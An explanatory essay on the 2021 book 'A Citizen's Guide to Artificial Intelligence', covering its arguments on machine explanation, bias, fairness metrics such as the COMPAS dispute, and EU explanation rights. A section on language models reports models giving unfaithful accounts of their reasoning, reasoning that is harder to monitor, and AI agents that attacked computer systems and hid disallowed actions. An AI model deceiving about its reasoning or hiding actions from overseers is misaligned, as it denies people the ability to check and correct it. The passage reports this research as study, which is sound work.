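# A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (2021): its arguments on transparency, bias and control

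## What is the book about, and how was it received?

*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a short book about the ethics, law and politics of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers derive rules from data. The philosopher John Zerilli was the lead author, and his co-authors were John Danaher, Colin Gavaghan, Alistair Knott, Joy Liddicoat, James Maclaurin and Merel Noorman. MIT Press published the hardback in the United States in February 2021. The authors wrote for people who live with automated decisions and vote on the rules that govern them. They address practical questions, such as whether to trust a program's output on an insurance claim or a bail request, and how anyone could check it.

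Seven people wrote the book, most of them from law or philosophy. Zerilli trained as a lawyer and moved into philosophy and cognitive science. New Books Network, a podcast publisher that featured the book, lists later posts at Oxford and Cambridge. Danaher is a legal scholar at the University of Galway who has also written on whether robots could deserve moral concern. Maclaurin is a philosopher, Gavaghan and Liddicoat are lawyers, and Knott is the group's computer scientist. Noorman studies how responsibility works when people share tasks with machines.

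Five of the book's authors, Gavaghan, Knott, Maclaurin, Zerilli and Liddicoat, had already written a long report together, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019). It came out of the first phase of a project on AI and law, which they finished in 2019 while all five were at the University of Otago in New Zealand. The New Zealand Law Foundation funded the project with a grant of $432,217 (University of Otago, 2019). They started with government because a small country can change how its own departments work without waiting for an international agreement, and because departments and technology companies use similar kinds of model.

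The book clearly builds on that project. The report has sections on control, transparency, bias, privacy, liability and human autonomy, and the book has a chapter on each. It also has a chapter on employment, the subject of the project's planned second phase. The main difference is that the report dealt with New Zealand's public sector, while the book also covers companies and political advertising and is written for readers in any country.

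### How a lender's model works

Gavaghan and colleagues use the term "predictive model" for any tool that estimates an unknown outcome from known inputs. For example, a bank can use facts about a loan applicant, along with records of how thousands of earlier loans ended, to estimate whether the applicant will repay. The term also covers estimates about the present, such as whether an application is forged.

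The bank's old records are the training set, a collection of cases in which both the inputs and the outcome are known. Training finds a general rule in those cases that also gives an answer for applicants who don't exactly match any earlier borrower. The idea is much older than computers. The insurer Equitable Life, founded in 1762, used tables of deaths by age to set its premiums, and the American company FICO produced its first computerised credit scores in 1958. Gavaghan and colleagues stress this continuity because the legal rules that already govern an old model may also cover a new one that resembles it.

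The easiest kind of rule to read is a weighted sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on past loans yields this score:

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debt as a share of yearly income)

A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns the score into a probability of default. This method is called logistic regression. An applicant with one missed payment and debts equal to half a year's income has a score of −1.2 and a default risk of about 23%. A second applicant with the same debts but three missed payments has a score of 0.4 and a risk of about 60%. If the bank refuses everyone above 30%, only the first applicant gets the loan. A loan officer can explain the refusal by saying that each missed payment adds 0.8 to the score and that two fewer would have been enough for approval.

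A decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of if-then questions, is about as easy to follow, but the more accurate versions combine the results of many trees and are harder to follow. Gavaghan and colleagues describe this as a frequent trade-off between how well people can understand a model and how well it predicts.

Neural networks are among the more difficult methods. A network is made of layers of simple units, joined by links that each have an adjustable number called a weight. The applicant's details enter at the first layer, pass through one or more layers of "hidden" units, and come out at the last layer as an estimate of risk. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. The training program compares each estimate with what the borrower did, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole set of records many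 times. Programmers often compare the process to walking downhill in fog, because each step lowers the error but the walk may end in a hollow that is not the lowest point.

Achintya Rao (2021), in *Friend or foe?*, a review for the magazine *Physics World*, calls the hidden units a complete black box even to the programmers who build them. This is slightly overstated, because the bank can print out every weight in the network. But unlike the 0.8 in the weighted sum above, a single weight in the network has no clear meaning by itself. The count of missed payments feeds many hidden units at once, each of which combines it with income, savings and the other inputs, and the next layer combines the results again. One missed payment may therefore sharply raise one applicant's estimated risk and barely change another's. Gavaghan and colleagues thought in 2019 that people had no chance of following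 how a deep network, one with many hidden layers, gets from input to output, and that anyone who wanted reasons from it would have to add a separate explanation tool.

Whatever the method, the model will make two kinds of mistake. It can flag someone who would have repaid as a likely defaulter (a false positive), or pass someone who then defaults (a false negative). Lowering the bank's cut-off from 30% to 20% reduces bad loans but turns away more good borrowers; raising it does the reverse. Statistics cannot determine which error is worse. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so those outcomes are missing from its records when it next trains the model.

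Another hazard is overfitting, in which the model fits chance patterns in the old records so closely that it fails on new applicants. The remedy is to test the model on cases not used in training, and to keep testing it, because borrowers change and a model trained on one population may do badly on another.

### The ten chapters

The first chapter explains how machine learning works. The next four cover transparency, bias, responsibility and liability, and control, and contain most of the arguments that reviewers have discussed. Chapter six covers privacy, including information that companies infer about people who never disclosed it. The chapters that follow cover autonomy, government, employment and regulation. According to Rao, readers can read the chapters in any order.

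*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* deals throughout with the kind of system a bank or benefits office might have bought, and contains little about runaway superintelligence. In the notice for a Cambridge Festival talk in March 2021, Zerilli wrote that superintelligence scenarios distract from the real problem of control, which is that people are already surrendering decisions to machines "too stupid to handle the tasks they're charged with".

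The chapter on autonomy is about influence over people's choices. A nudge influences a choice by changing how the options are presented, without forbidding any of them, and an algorithm can tailor the nudge to the person. MIT Press's description of the book lists nudging algorithms alongside manipulation by targeted political advertisements. According to a Forbes reviewer, the authors worry that AI and weak regulation allow governments and a few companies to sway people far more easily and in ways that are much harder to see. The employment chapter covers the effect of automation on the workplace, and the same reviewer thought much of its material was familiar from elsewhere.

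### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers liked the book but disagreed, mostly about how hard it is to read. Karl Reimer, a philosophy and public policy graduate writing in the LSE Review of Books in September 2021, called the authors "exemplary in the clarity of their explanations" and said he would recommend the book to anyone. Rao found it well timed and thoroughly researched, but "not a brisk read", with new concepts on nearly every page and legal processes "described in excruciating detail". Brian Clegg gave it four stars on the Popular Science book site. The seven names on the cover had made him fear a "thesis written by committee", and he was pleased to find "a very good book", though he thought the writing academic and in places "a bit of a trudge".

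These judgements are more compatible than they seem, because each explanation is clear but there are a great many of them. Clegg enjoyed a box on the legal difference between an appeal and a review, but he thought such care was one reason the book is slow going. He recommended it above all to people in government who have to make decisions about AI, and they may be more likely to read it than the citizens in its title.

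The Forbes review was less detailed and a little less enthusiastic. Penguin Random House, which distributes the book, quotes the review's praise for "a nice, high-level view of some of the issues". The reviewer also advised readers to skim the opening chapter, and objected to its remark that unsupervised learning is hard to evaluate because it has no specific task. Unsupervised learning means finding patterns in data that nobody has labelled with the right answers, and the reviewer pointed out that companies use it for a specific job, spotting unusual activity that may be an attack. The objection is fair, but it affects little of the book's argument, because lending, bail and benefits models mostly learn from cases with known outcomes, as the bank's does.

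The reviewer's more serious complaint was that the authors explain things better than they draw conclusions from them. Reimer similarly found the book "uneven" and its coverage thin, and said that the authors tend to identify a problem, offer case studies and then conclude that society must think carefully about AI. His main example is the chapter on government, where the authors describe a trade-off between efficiency and legitimacy. As officials gain discretion that no voter gave them, they grow more distant from the citizens they serve. Reimer agrees that this trade-off exists but thinks the authors do too little with it.

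He illustrates it with the British school examinations of 2020. The pandemic had cancelled months of teaching and the exams themselves, so teachers supplied the grades. Teachers tend to give pupils the benefit of the doubt, according to Civil Service World's *Five data-ethics and AI experts on... what we can learn*, so Ofqual, England's exam regulator, tried to bring the grades back into line with earlier years. Its model fitted each school's pupils to the school's past spread of results, using their teachers' rankings. Roughly, if a tenth of a school's pupils had usually earned the top grade in a subject, the top tenth of the 2020 ranking would get it, and a strong pupil just below that line would not.

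Some pupils received A-level grades below their teachers' predictions and lost the university places they had hoped for. Crowds protested in the streets against "the algorithm". The government and Ofqual first defended the method as the least bad one available, then abandoned it. In *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Jones and Safak (2020) accepted that standardising grades by algorithm could in principle have solved a difficult problem on a huge scale. They blamed the way it was done, and called for a more open, accountable and inclusive process. In the version of their article at The Good Men Project, they wrote that Ofqual had seemingly chosen the goal of "maintaining standards", which put a high priority on avoiding grade inflation.

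The exam case bears on legitimacy because of that choice of goal. The rule was simple enough to state in a sentence, so a pupil could understand how the grade was produced and still object that earlier pupils' results had helped decide it, and that nobody had asked whether keeping grades stable justified this. Reimer wanted the government chapter to go on to discuss whether an AI system can itself hold legitimate authority. The exam case suggests that who chooses the system's purpose is a more pressing question.

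But the complaint about weak conclusions isn't fair to the book as a whole. The authors argue that critics demand more transparency from machines than human decision-makers can offer. Rao was "largely unconvinced", which would be an odd response to a mere call for reflection. Zerilli's thesis about control is also a claim that evidence could count against. In the final chapter, the authors suggest a specialist regulator for AI, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration.

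Reimer's complaint is harder to dismiss when applied to its original target, the chapter on government. Five of the book's authors had already asked the New Zealand government for specific measures, which the University of Otago listed when it announced their report: a public register of predictive algorithms, public inspection, explanations that lay people can follow, and regular published checks of accuracy. As Reimer describes it, the chapter goes no further than calling for careful thought, which is a step back from those requests.

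### Later life of the book

The book received little attention in academic journals. Brantley (2023) gave it two pages in the *Journal of Web Librarianship*, and the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists it in an online research library. There is little public evidence that courses have been built on it or that it is heavily cited. One reason may be that scholars already had access to the arguments, since Rao noticed considerable overlap with the authors' earlier papers. The general press showed more interest, and the technology site Engadget published an excerpt on the harm that biased AI can do to users.

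A paperback followed at the end of 2025. It is very probably a reprint, since it has the same 232 pages as the 2021 hardback and neither MIT Press's listing nor the one at the bookseller Better Read mentions a revision. Better Read's author biography still describes Zerilli as about to take up an Oxford fellowship "from 2021". The original text predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so readers can expect arguments about systems that score and sort people, and little or nothing about systems that hold conversations or carry out long tasks alone.

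## Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

The book's chapter on transparency opens with an anecdote suggesting that people shouldn't trust a technology unless they can investigate it. What they should investigate depends on what "transparency" means. Reimer lists responsibility, accountability, accessibility and inspectability among the chapter's topics, and the authors' map of the subject also includes explainability and intelligibility.

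A refused loan applicant could want any of six kinds of transparency. Responsibility concerns who chose the lending model and who runs it, and accountability concerns whether those people must answer for its mistakes. Accessibility concerns whether the applicant can get the relevant information, since a bank may keep thorough records and show them to nobody. Inspectability means that someone can examine the model's workings, and intelligibility means that this person can follow them. Explainability is the degree to which the bank can account for the refusal in terms people understand.

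Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes grades of intelligibility. A short weighted sum, like the one in the lending example, is "fathomable" because a person can take in the whole model at once and work through it. A combination of hundreds of decision trees is too big for that, but an expert can still inspect it piece by piece. A deep network allows neither and is merely "tractable", because its calculations are open to view but don't reveal the reasons for its outputs. Zerilli puts people in the same class as deep networks, and much of the case against a double standard depends on that comparison.

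### The argument for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan set out the full argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), before the book appeared. They criticised a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and law, even if these were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues objected that doctors and judges don't meet this standard either, so the rule could keep better tools out of the fields with most to gain from them.

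*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* starts its argument with how people make decisions. It quotes a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one, though no refusal letter would mention appearance. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents afterwards for support. A sentencing judge can state how much weight each factor received, but the process that set those weights stays hidden. People are also often wrong about their own motives, and invent plausible reasons without noticing. Appeals don't expose much of this either, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

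People nevertheless find reasons useful, and *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* explains why using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses the way the parts of a thing work together, as when a mechanic consults a diagram of a chainsaw. The intentional stance treats something as a rational agent and explains what it does by its beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and wants to save for a house. A complete record of her brain activity would be far longer and wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know why she stayed in. Dennett also applied this stance to chess computers, whose moves an opponent can predict fairly well by assuming that the program knows the rules and wants to win.

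Judges and officials explain their decisions by giving reasons, and nobody has required more of them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines doing the same jobs should give the same kind of explanation. For example, a bank should tell an applicant which factors counted and how much, but it need not describe the layers of its neural network.

Zerilli later made the conclusion more precise. He argues that an explanation is often good enough if it is brief enough to understand and lets people predict what the system would do with other inputs. Prediction matters because an explanation that predicts nothing gives no evidence that the factors it cites affected the decision. He asks only that such explanations predict a machine's decisions as well as people's reasons predict their own. This standard is hard to apply, and Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully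 people's reasons reflect their motives.

A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence argues that checks should be stricter when the stakes are higher. For parole decisions or medical screening, it recommends certification and regular checks of how well the decision-maker performs. For ranking web pages, certification alone may be enough. The book applies the same principle to the worry that one algorithm can rule over millions of people. Human officials also differ in how many people they affect, and one who can send an army to war should face closer scrutiny than a clerk.

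*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* supports a legal right to an explanation and disputes only the form it should take. It also accepts that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if they became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. It does not think this justifies demanding more *transparency* from machines, because, as far as its authors knew, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

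Zerilli adds some exceptions. Engineers need a design-level account to repair a malfunction, and sometimes a true explanation is baffling without further knowledge. For example, a medical model might show that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. Sending them home from hospital as low-risk patients would therefore be dangerous.

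*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that may help explain why people trust human reasons more, even though those reasons reveal so little. Participants read about a person or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, checking a scan for disease or choosing whom to hire from video interviews. In all three cases, they rated their understanding of the human's process more highly. Other participants first had to explain how the person or algorithm would make the decision, which tends to make people realise how little they know. Their ratings fell for both, but further for the human expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

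Bonezzi's team thinks people project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto machines. When participants reflected on how they differed from a radiologist, they rated their understanding of the radiologist lower, but the same exercise with an algorithm did not have this effect. These results support the suspicion in A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence that people overestimate how transparent human deciders are. They don't settle how much explanation to require of machines, since one could respond by requiring more from both people and machines. Young points out that people may trust judges because of their long training and record, and that an algorithm would need comparable evidence of good decisions.

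### Four ways to explain an insurance price

Zerilli and colleagues reprint an example from Reuben Binns and colleagues to show what a reasons-level explanation from a machine might look like. In it, a car insurer uses a model to predict accidents, and a driver wants to know why she missed the cheapest rate.

| Style | What the insurer tells the driver |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Her age and experience lower her predicted risk a lot, and keeping to speed limits lowers it a little. Night trips raise it, and so, to a lesser degree, does her monthly mileage. |
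| Demographic | 31% of drivers in their thirties got the cheapest rate, as did 26% of people who regularly drive at night. |
| Case-based | Claire, an earlier customer aged 38 with 18 years' experience, drove 850 miles a month and made a quarter of her trips at night. She had an accident within a year. |
| Sensitivity | The driver would have got the cheapest rate with 10% or less of her driving at night, or with 700 miles or less a month. |

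*A Citizen's Guide* prefers the input-influence and sensitivity styles. The first resembles a judge's sentencing remarks, and the second shows the driver something she could change, just as the loan officer could tell an applicant that two fewer missed payments would have been enough. The demographic style is much weaker. Learning that 26% of night drivers qualified doesn't tell this driver why she is among the other 74%. Claire's accident doesn't prove much either, though a comparison with her might help the driver spot an error in her own record.

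Even with a sensitivity-style explanation, a nurse on night shifts would learn exactly what to change but be unable to change it. She might also want to know whether night driving really causes accidents among people like her, which she couldn't find out without the insurer's data.

Software can produce such explanations without examining the network's internal workings. It changes one input at a time and records how the output changes. A well-known tool called LIME makes many small changes to a single case and fits a simple model that imitates how the network treats similar cases. Its developers used it on a network trained to tell wolves from huskies, and found that the network relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Zerilli thinks this shows how useful a shallow explanation can be, since anyone who learns that the classification was based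 on snow can reject it without knowing the network's weights.

The simple model still only imitates the original. If dozens of inputs matter about equally, a short list of them will mislead, and a full list will be too long to use. An explanation might also cite race for a high reoffending score when the model never received race as an input and relied on criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, provided that it predicts the scores. That seems right for someone investigating discrimination, but the explanation is less helpful to a prisoner who wants to correct a mistake in the record, because it points to the wrong entry.

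### The objections

One reviewer of the book dismissed the single standard for people and machines because people didn't create themselves, whereas engineers build AI systems and can make them more transparent. The authors could reply that engineers design only a network's training process, not the rules it learns, so they can't simply add transparency. But this reply fails wherever a simpler model predicts about as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The authors have little reason to resist this where it loses little or no accuracy, since they too consider transparency desirable.

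Rao made a different complaint, that judges often do explain their verdicts and draw on experience that nobody could reduce to numbers for an algorithm. A Citizen's Guide denies only that those reasons reveal how the judge's mind reached the verdict, and experience that nobody can put into numbers is a good example of what stays hidden. Rao's point is more useful as a reminder that written reasons let an appeal court test a judgment against the law and the evidence, whatever went on in the judge's head. A bank's explanation would serve a similar purpose only if someone had the power to overturn the decision when the explanation was bad.

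Two philosophers defended a double standard with two arguments, in a reply on which Zerilli commented extensively. The first concerns Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle for the aircraft, and an automatic system that relied on this one sensor pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly. Investigators had to look at the design to see what went wrong. The philosophers accept that a design-level account can also matter for people, as when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities. But engineers can examine and change a machine's design much more easily than anyone can do the same with a brain. They are also more responsible for it, so the philosophers think higher standards should be the default.

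On this view, machines can be more transparent than people, a claim the 2018 paper had found nobody making. Zerilli had already allowed for design-level accounts of malfunctions, so the two sides hardly disagree about the crash. The remaining question is who needs such an account. Crash investigators and regulators plainly do, but the philosophers' argument gives no reason for an insurer to send every driver a description of its network.

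Their second argument is that some networks have no intentional-stance explanation at all. Suppose a network looks for dogs in pictures with 1,200 inputs, one per pixel, and relies heavily on this combination of them:

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

This quantity doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs. A tool might correctly show that the answer for one picture would have changed if the second pixel had been blue, but the same explanation might be wrong for the next picture. Dennett requires an intentional explanation to predict behaviour reliably, so this explanation fails his test.

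Zerilli's best answer is that an explanation may be highly simplified as long as it predicts well. "The network relies on snow" doesn't match any single calculation inside the wolf detector, but people can use it to predict when the detector will go wrong. If no simple account predicts a system's behaviour, Zerilli's own conditions require a deeper one. The disagreement is then about particular systems, and testers can settle it by checking whether people who have read the explanations can predict new outputs.

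Another critic argues that giving reasons also shapes how people behave later, which philosophers call "mindshaping". When a recruiter tells a candidate that she lacked experience, he commits himself to treating experience the same way next time, and colleagues will complain if he doesn't. The critic reinterprets some experiments that others had used to show how unreliable human reasons are. Researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures and asked for reasons. Most participants didn't notice and justified a choice they hadn't made. But when they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. An explanation tool such as LIME doesn't change the network it describes in this way, so a tool that gives the wrong reason today may keep giving it.

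This difference is real, and the 2018 paper overlooked it, but it is less help to the person who receives the explanation. If the recruiter actually rejected the candidate for her accent, the explanation he gave her is false even if he later judges other candidates consistently on experience. The critic also acknowledges that nobody had directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict decisions.

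Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that opaque machines may be no less transparent than people, but denies that this answers the complaint about their opacity. Hill argues that people tolerate human opacity because humans' hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person and safe, whereas those of AI systems vary with their data and goals, and change quickly. They could lead a system to fulfil its instructions in a disastrous way that no human would choose, or to invent new and better-concealed forms of racism. Hill would ask for the same transparency from a new kind of human who varied as much, so the demand isn't a prejudice against machines.

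I don't see a good way around this for the general claim that equal transparency is enough. The best reply draws on the book's own proposal about stakes, since regular performance checks can catch harmful decisions even when nobody can explain them. Such checks work fairly well for a bail model that makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times, but less well for a rare disaster, which may not appear in any earlier check.

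### Language models that give their own reasons

The systems in these papers mostly produce a score, which a separate tool then explains. A language model can explain its own answers in fluent prose, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This weakens the mindshaping objection a little, because the written reasoning can influence the answer. Having the reasoning in writing also makes it easy to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

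In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In another Anthropic experiment that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

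The models' behavior closely resembles that of people who defend a choice they never made, which supports the book's claim that human and machine opacity are similar. But the resemblance is also a reason not to accept the models' explanations. Someone who read the reasoning and saw no mention of the hint would expect the same answer without it, and would often be wrong, so these explanations fail Zerilli's test of prediction.

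Newer models may be harder to check this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Zerilli's assumption that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives is still reasonable for a credit model, but not for these agents.

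Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have scaled back their hopes of explaining a whole network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how its authors' team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey's team has made a similar change, and now puts more effort into monitoring internal activity for signs of misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic already runs some monitors of this kind, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

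The authors were right that a complete account of a network's inner workings was too much to ask, since even the companies that build the networks can't produce one. Their preference for reasons over "architectural innards" is now less convincing, because looking inside a language model has become one of the main ways to find out whether the reasons it gives are true.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

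European law gives the book's argument more support. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only a non-binding recital mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

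The EU Court of Justice settled this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

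The authors had recommended something similar seven years earlier. The court's suggestion is in effect a sensitivity explanation, and the court rejected the formula for much the same reason they did, because the person affected couldn't use it. The ruling is stricter in one respect, since the explanation has to describe what the company actually did with the data and can't be a plausible story made up afterwards.

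Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't. It applies to decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, even when a person makes the final decision. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation using the system for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This account again resembles the reasons an official would give, and it doesn't have to describe the network's internal workings.

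Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, doubts that such explanations are enough. Many people don't know they have a right to them. And a claimant who learns why a program refused her benefits still learns little about where its data came from, what commercial interests shaped it or whether it treats whole groups unfairly. To find that out, an outside inspector would need access to the system and to many claimants' records, which a letter about one refusal can't provide.

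## Can predictions about people be fair and private, and who should check them?

Bias can come from the decision-maker or from the information the decision-maker receives. Gavaghan and colleagues call a bias intrinsic when it lies in a system's design, structure or rules, or when past inputs have permanently changed these. Extrinsic bias comes from inputs that have no lasting effect, so correcting them removes it. For example, a loan officer who turns down an applicant because of a wrong entry in her file has an extrinsic bias. An officer who has feared the applicant's ethnic group since childhood has an intrinsic bias and may keep refusing her whatever the file contains.

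The authors think extrinsic bias is the more immediate problem for machines, and that it is in principle easier to overcome than people's ingrained prejudice. They accept that algorithms can also be intrinsically biased, partly because the people who design them are mostly white, male and technically educated, but they expect this to matter less than bad data. Rao reports a similarly hopeful argument in the book, that algorithms can help overcome human bias by weighing many more factors than a person can, along with a warning that both building and training a model "are open to bias".

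### How far better data can help

The claim is strongest where the training data leave people out. New Zealand's online passport system once rejected an Asian man's photograph because it judged his eyes to be closed, and speech recognition has often been less accurate for women's voices. In both cases engineers know which faces or voices are missing, so they can add them, retrain the system and measure whether the errors fall. Copyright and privacy law may limit the data they can get.

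Records of past discrimination are harder to repair. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records will treat the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. Even if every record is accurate, adding more won't help, because nobody has a list of the offences police missed.

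Gavaghan and colleagues recognise that more varied data can't fix this, but they still deny that the bias is intrinsic, arguing that the data don't affect the system's internal structure. That is hard to reconcile with how a neural network learns, since training makes lasting changes to its weights. A better defence is that engineers can discard the weights and train again, which nobody can do with a judge. But the engineers would need better records to train on, so the authors' optimism is much less justified here than in the passport case.

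Fixed rules do not always treat minorities better than human discretion does. A 2009 report by Bronwyn Morrison for New Zealand's Ministry of Justice, which Gavaghan and colleagues cite, described how mandatory sentencing in South Australia fell most harshly on Aboriginal youth.

Language models raise the problem in a new form, because they learn from vast amounts of text that no employer could correct. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women somewhat higher than equally qualified men, but scored black men lower. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

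In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in plain tests of language models assessing job candidates, but often failed once they added realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The researchers found the directions in the models' internal activity that represented race and gender and neutralised them, which cut the gaps to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

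These results partly support the book's claim, because a researcher can send a model the same CV thousands of times under different names and then edit the model, neither of which is possible with a human recruiter. But the bias was in the trained model and persisted even when the inputs were correct, which makes it intrinsic by the book's own definition. One study also found bias against black men and the other found bias in their favour, so an employer that assumes its model repeats familiar prejudices may "correct" it in the wrong direction.

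### COMPAS and the meaning of fairness

Measuring bias requires a standard of fairness, and the best-known dispute about which standard to use concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

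Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The University of Otago's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019), the press release for the New Zealand report, mentions only the criticism that COMPAS overstated black prisoners' risk of reoffending. Both sides had evidence for their claims because they used different standards.

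Gavaghan and colleagues describe three definitions of fairness. The first is ignoring protected traits, so the model may not use race, gender or close substitutes for them. The second, error-rate balance, requires the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses to each be the same in every group. The third, calibration, requires a score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group, so that if 10% of white applicants with a certain score default, 10% of black applicants with that score do too.

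Ignoring protected traits can make predictions less fair. Women are less likely to commit another violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender will overstate women's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected defendant Eric Loomis's objection to the use of gender in COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, because including gender made the tool more accurate.

Removing a trait may also change very little. RoC\*RoI, a tool that New Zealand's prison service uses to predict reoffending, originally included ethnicity. In 2003 the service found that it could reduce the weight on ethnicity to zero and keep the same accuracy by adjusting the other variables. This may have reassured the public, but the other variables were so closely correlated with ethnicity that they carried much of the same information. Emily Keddell, a social work researcher, objected that every one of these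 variables, including age at first offence and number of convictions, would over-identify Māori as high risk.

Calibrated scores can still be unfair. A bank could score people only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse reliable black borrowers who live in poorer areas.

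### Why the standards conflict

An invented example shows why Northpointe could satisfy one standard and fail another. In two groups of 100 people, each person receives a high or low score. In both groups, 60% of people with high scores and 10% of people with low scores reoffend, so the scores are calibrated. But half of Group A reoffends, compared with a fifth of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
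|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| High scores | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Low scores | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| False alarms among people who don't reoffend | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Misses among people who reoffend | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Calibration determines how many high scores each group gets. If h people in a group have high scores, then 0.6h + 0.1(100 − h) people reoffend. This must equal 50 in Group A, so h = 80, and 20 in Group B, so h = 20. In both groups, 40% of high scores are false alarms. That means false alarms affect 32 of the 50 people in Group A who don't reoffend, but only 8 of the 80 in Group B.

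The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a general formula in 2017:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

p is the share of the group that reoffends (its base rate), v is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and m is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.96 = 64% for Group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10% for Group B. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false-alarm rates must differ.

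If the tool's error rates are made equal, a high score means a different risk in each group. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 20% of the people in each group who won't reoffend and misses 20% of those who will. Group A then has 50 high scores, of which 40 are correct, and Group B has 32, of which 16 are correct. A high score therefore means an 80% risk in Group A and a 50% risk in Group B. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict between equal error rates and scores that mean the same in both groups.

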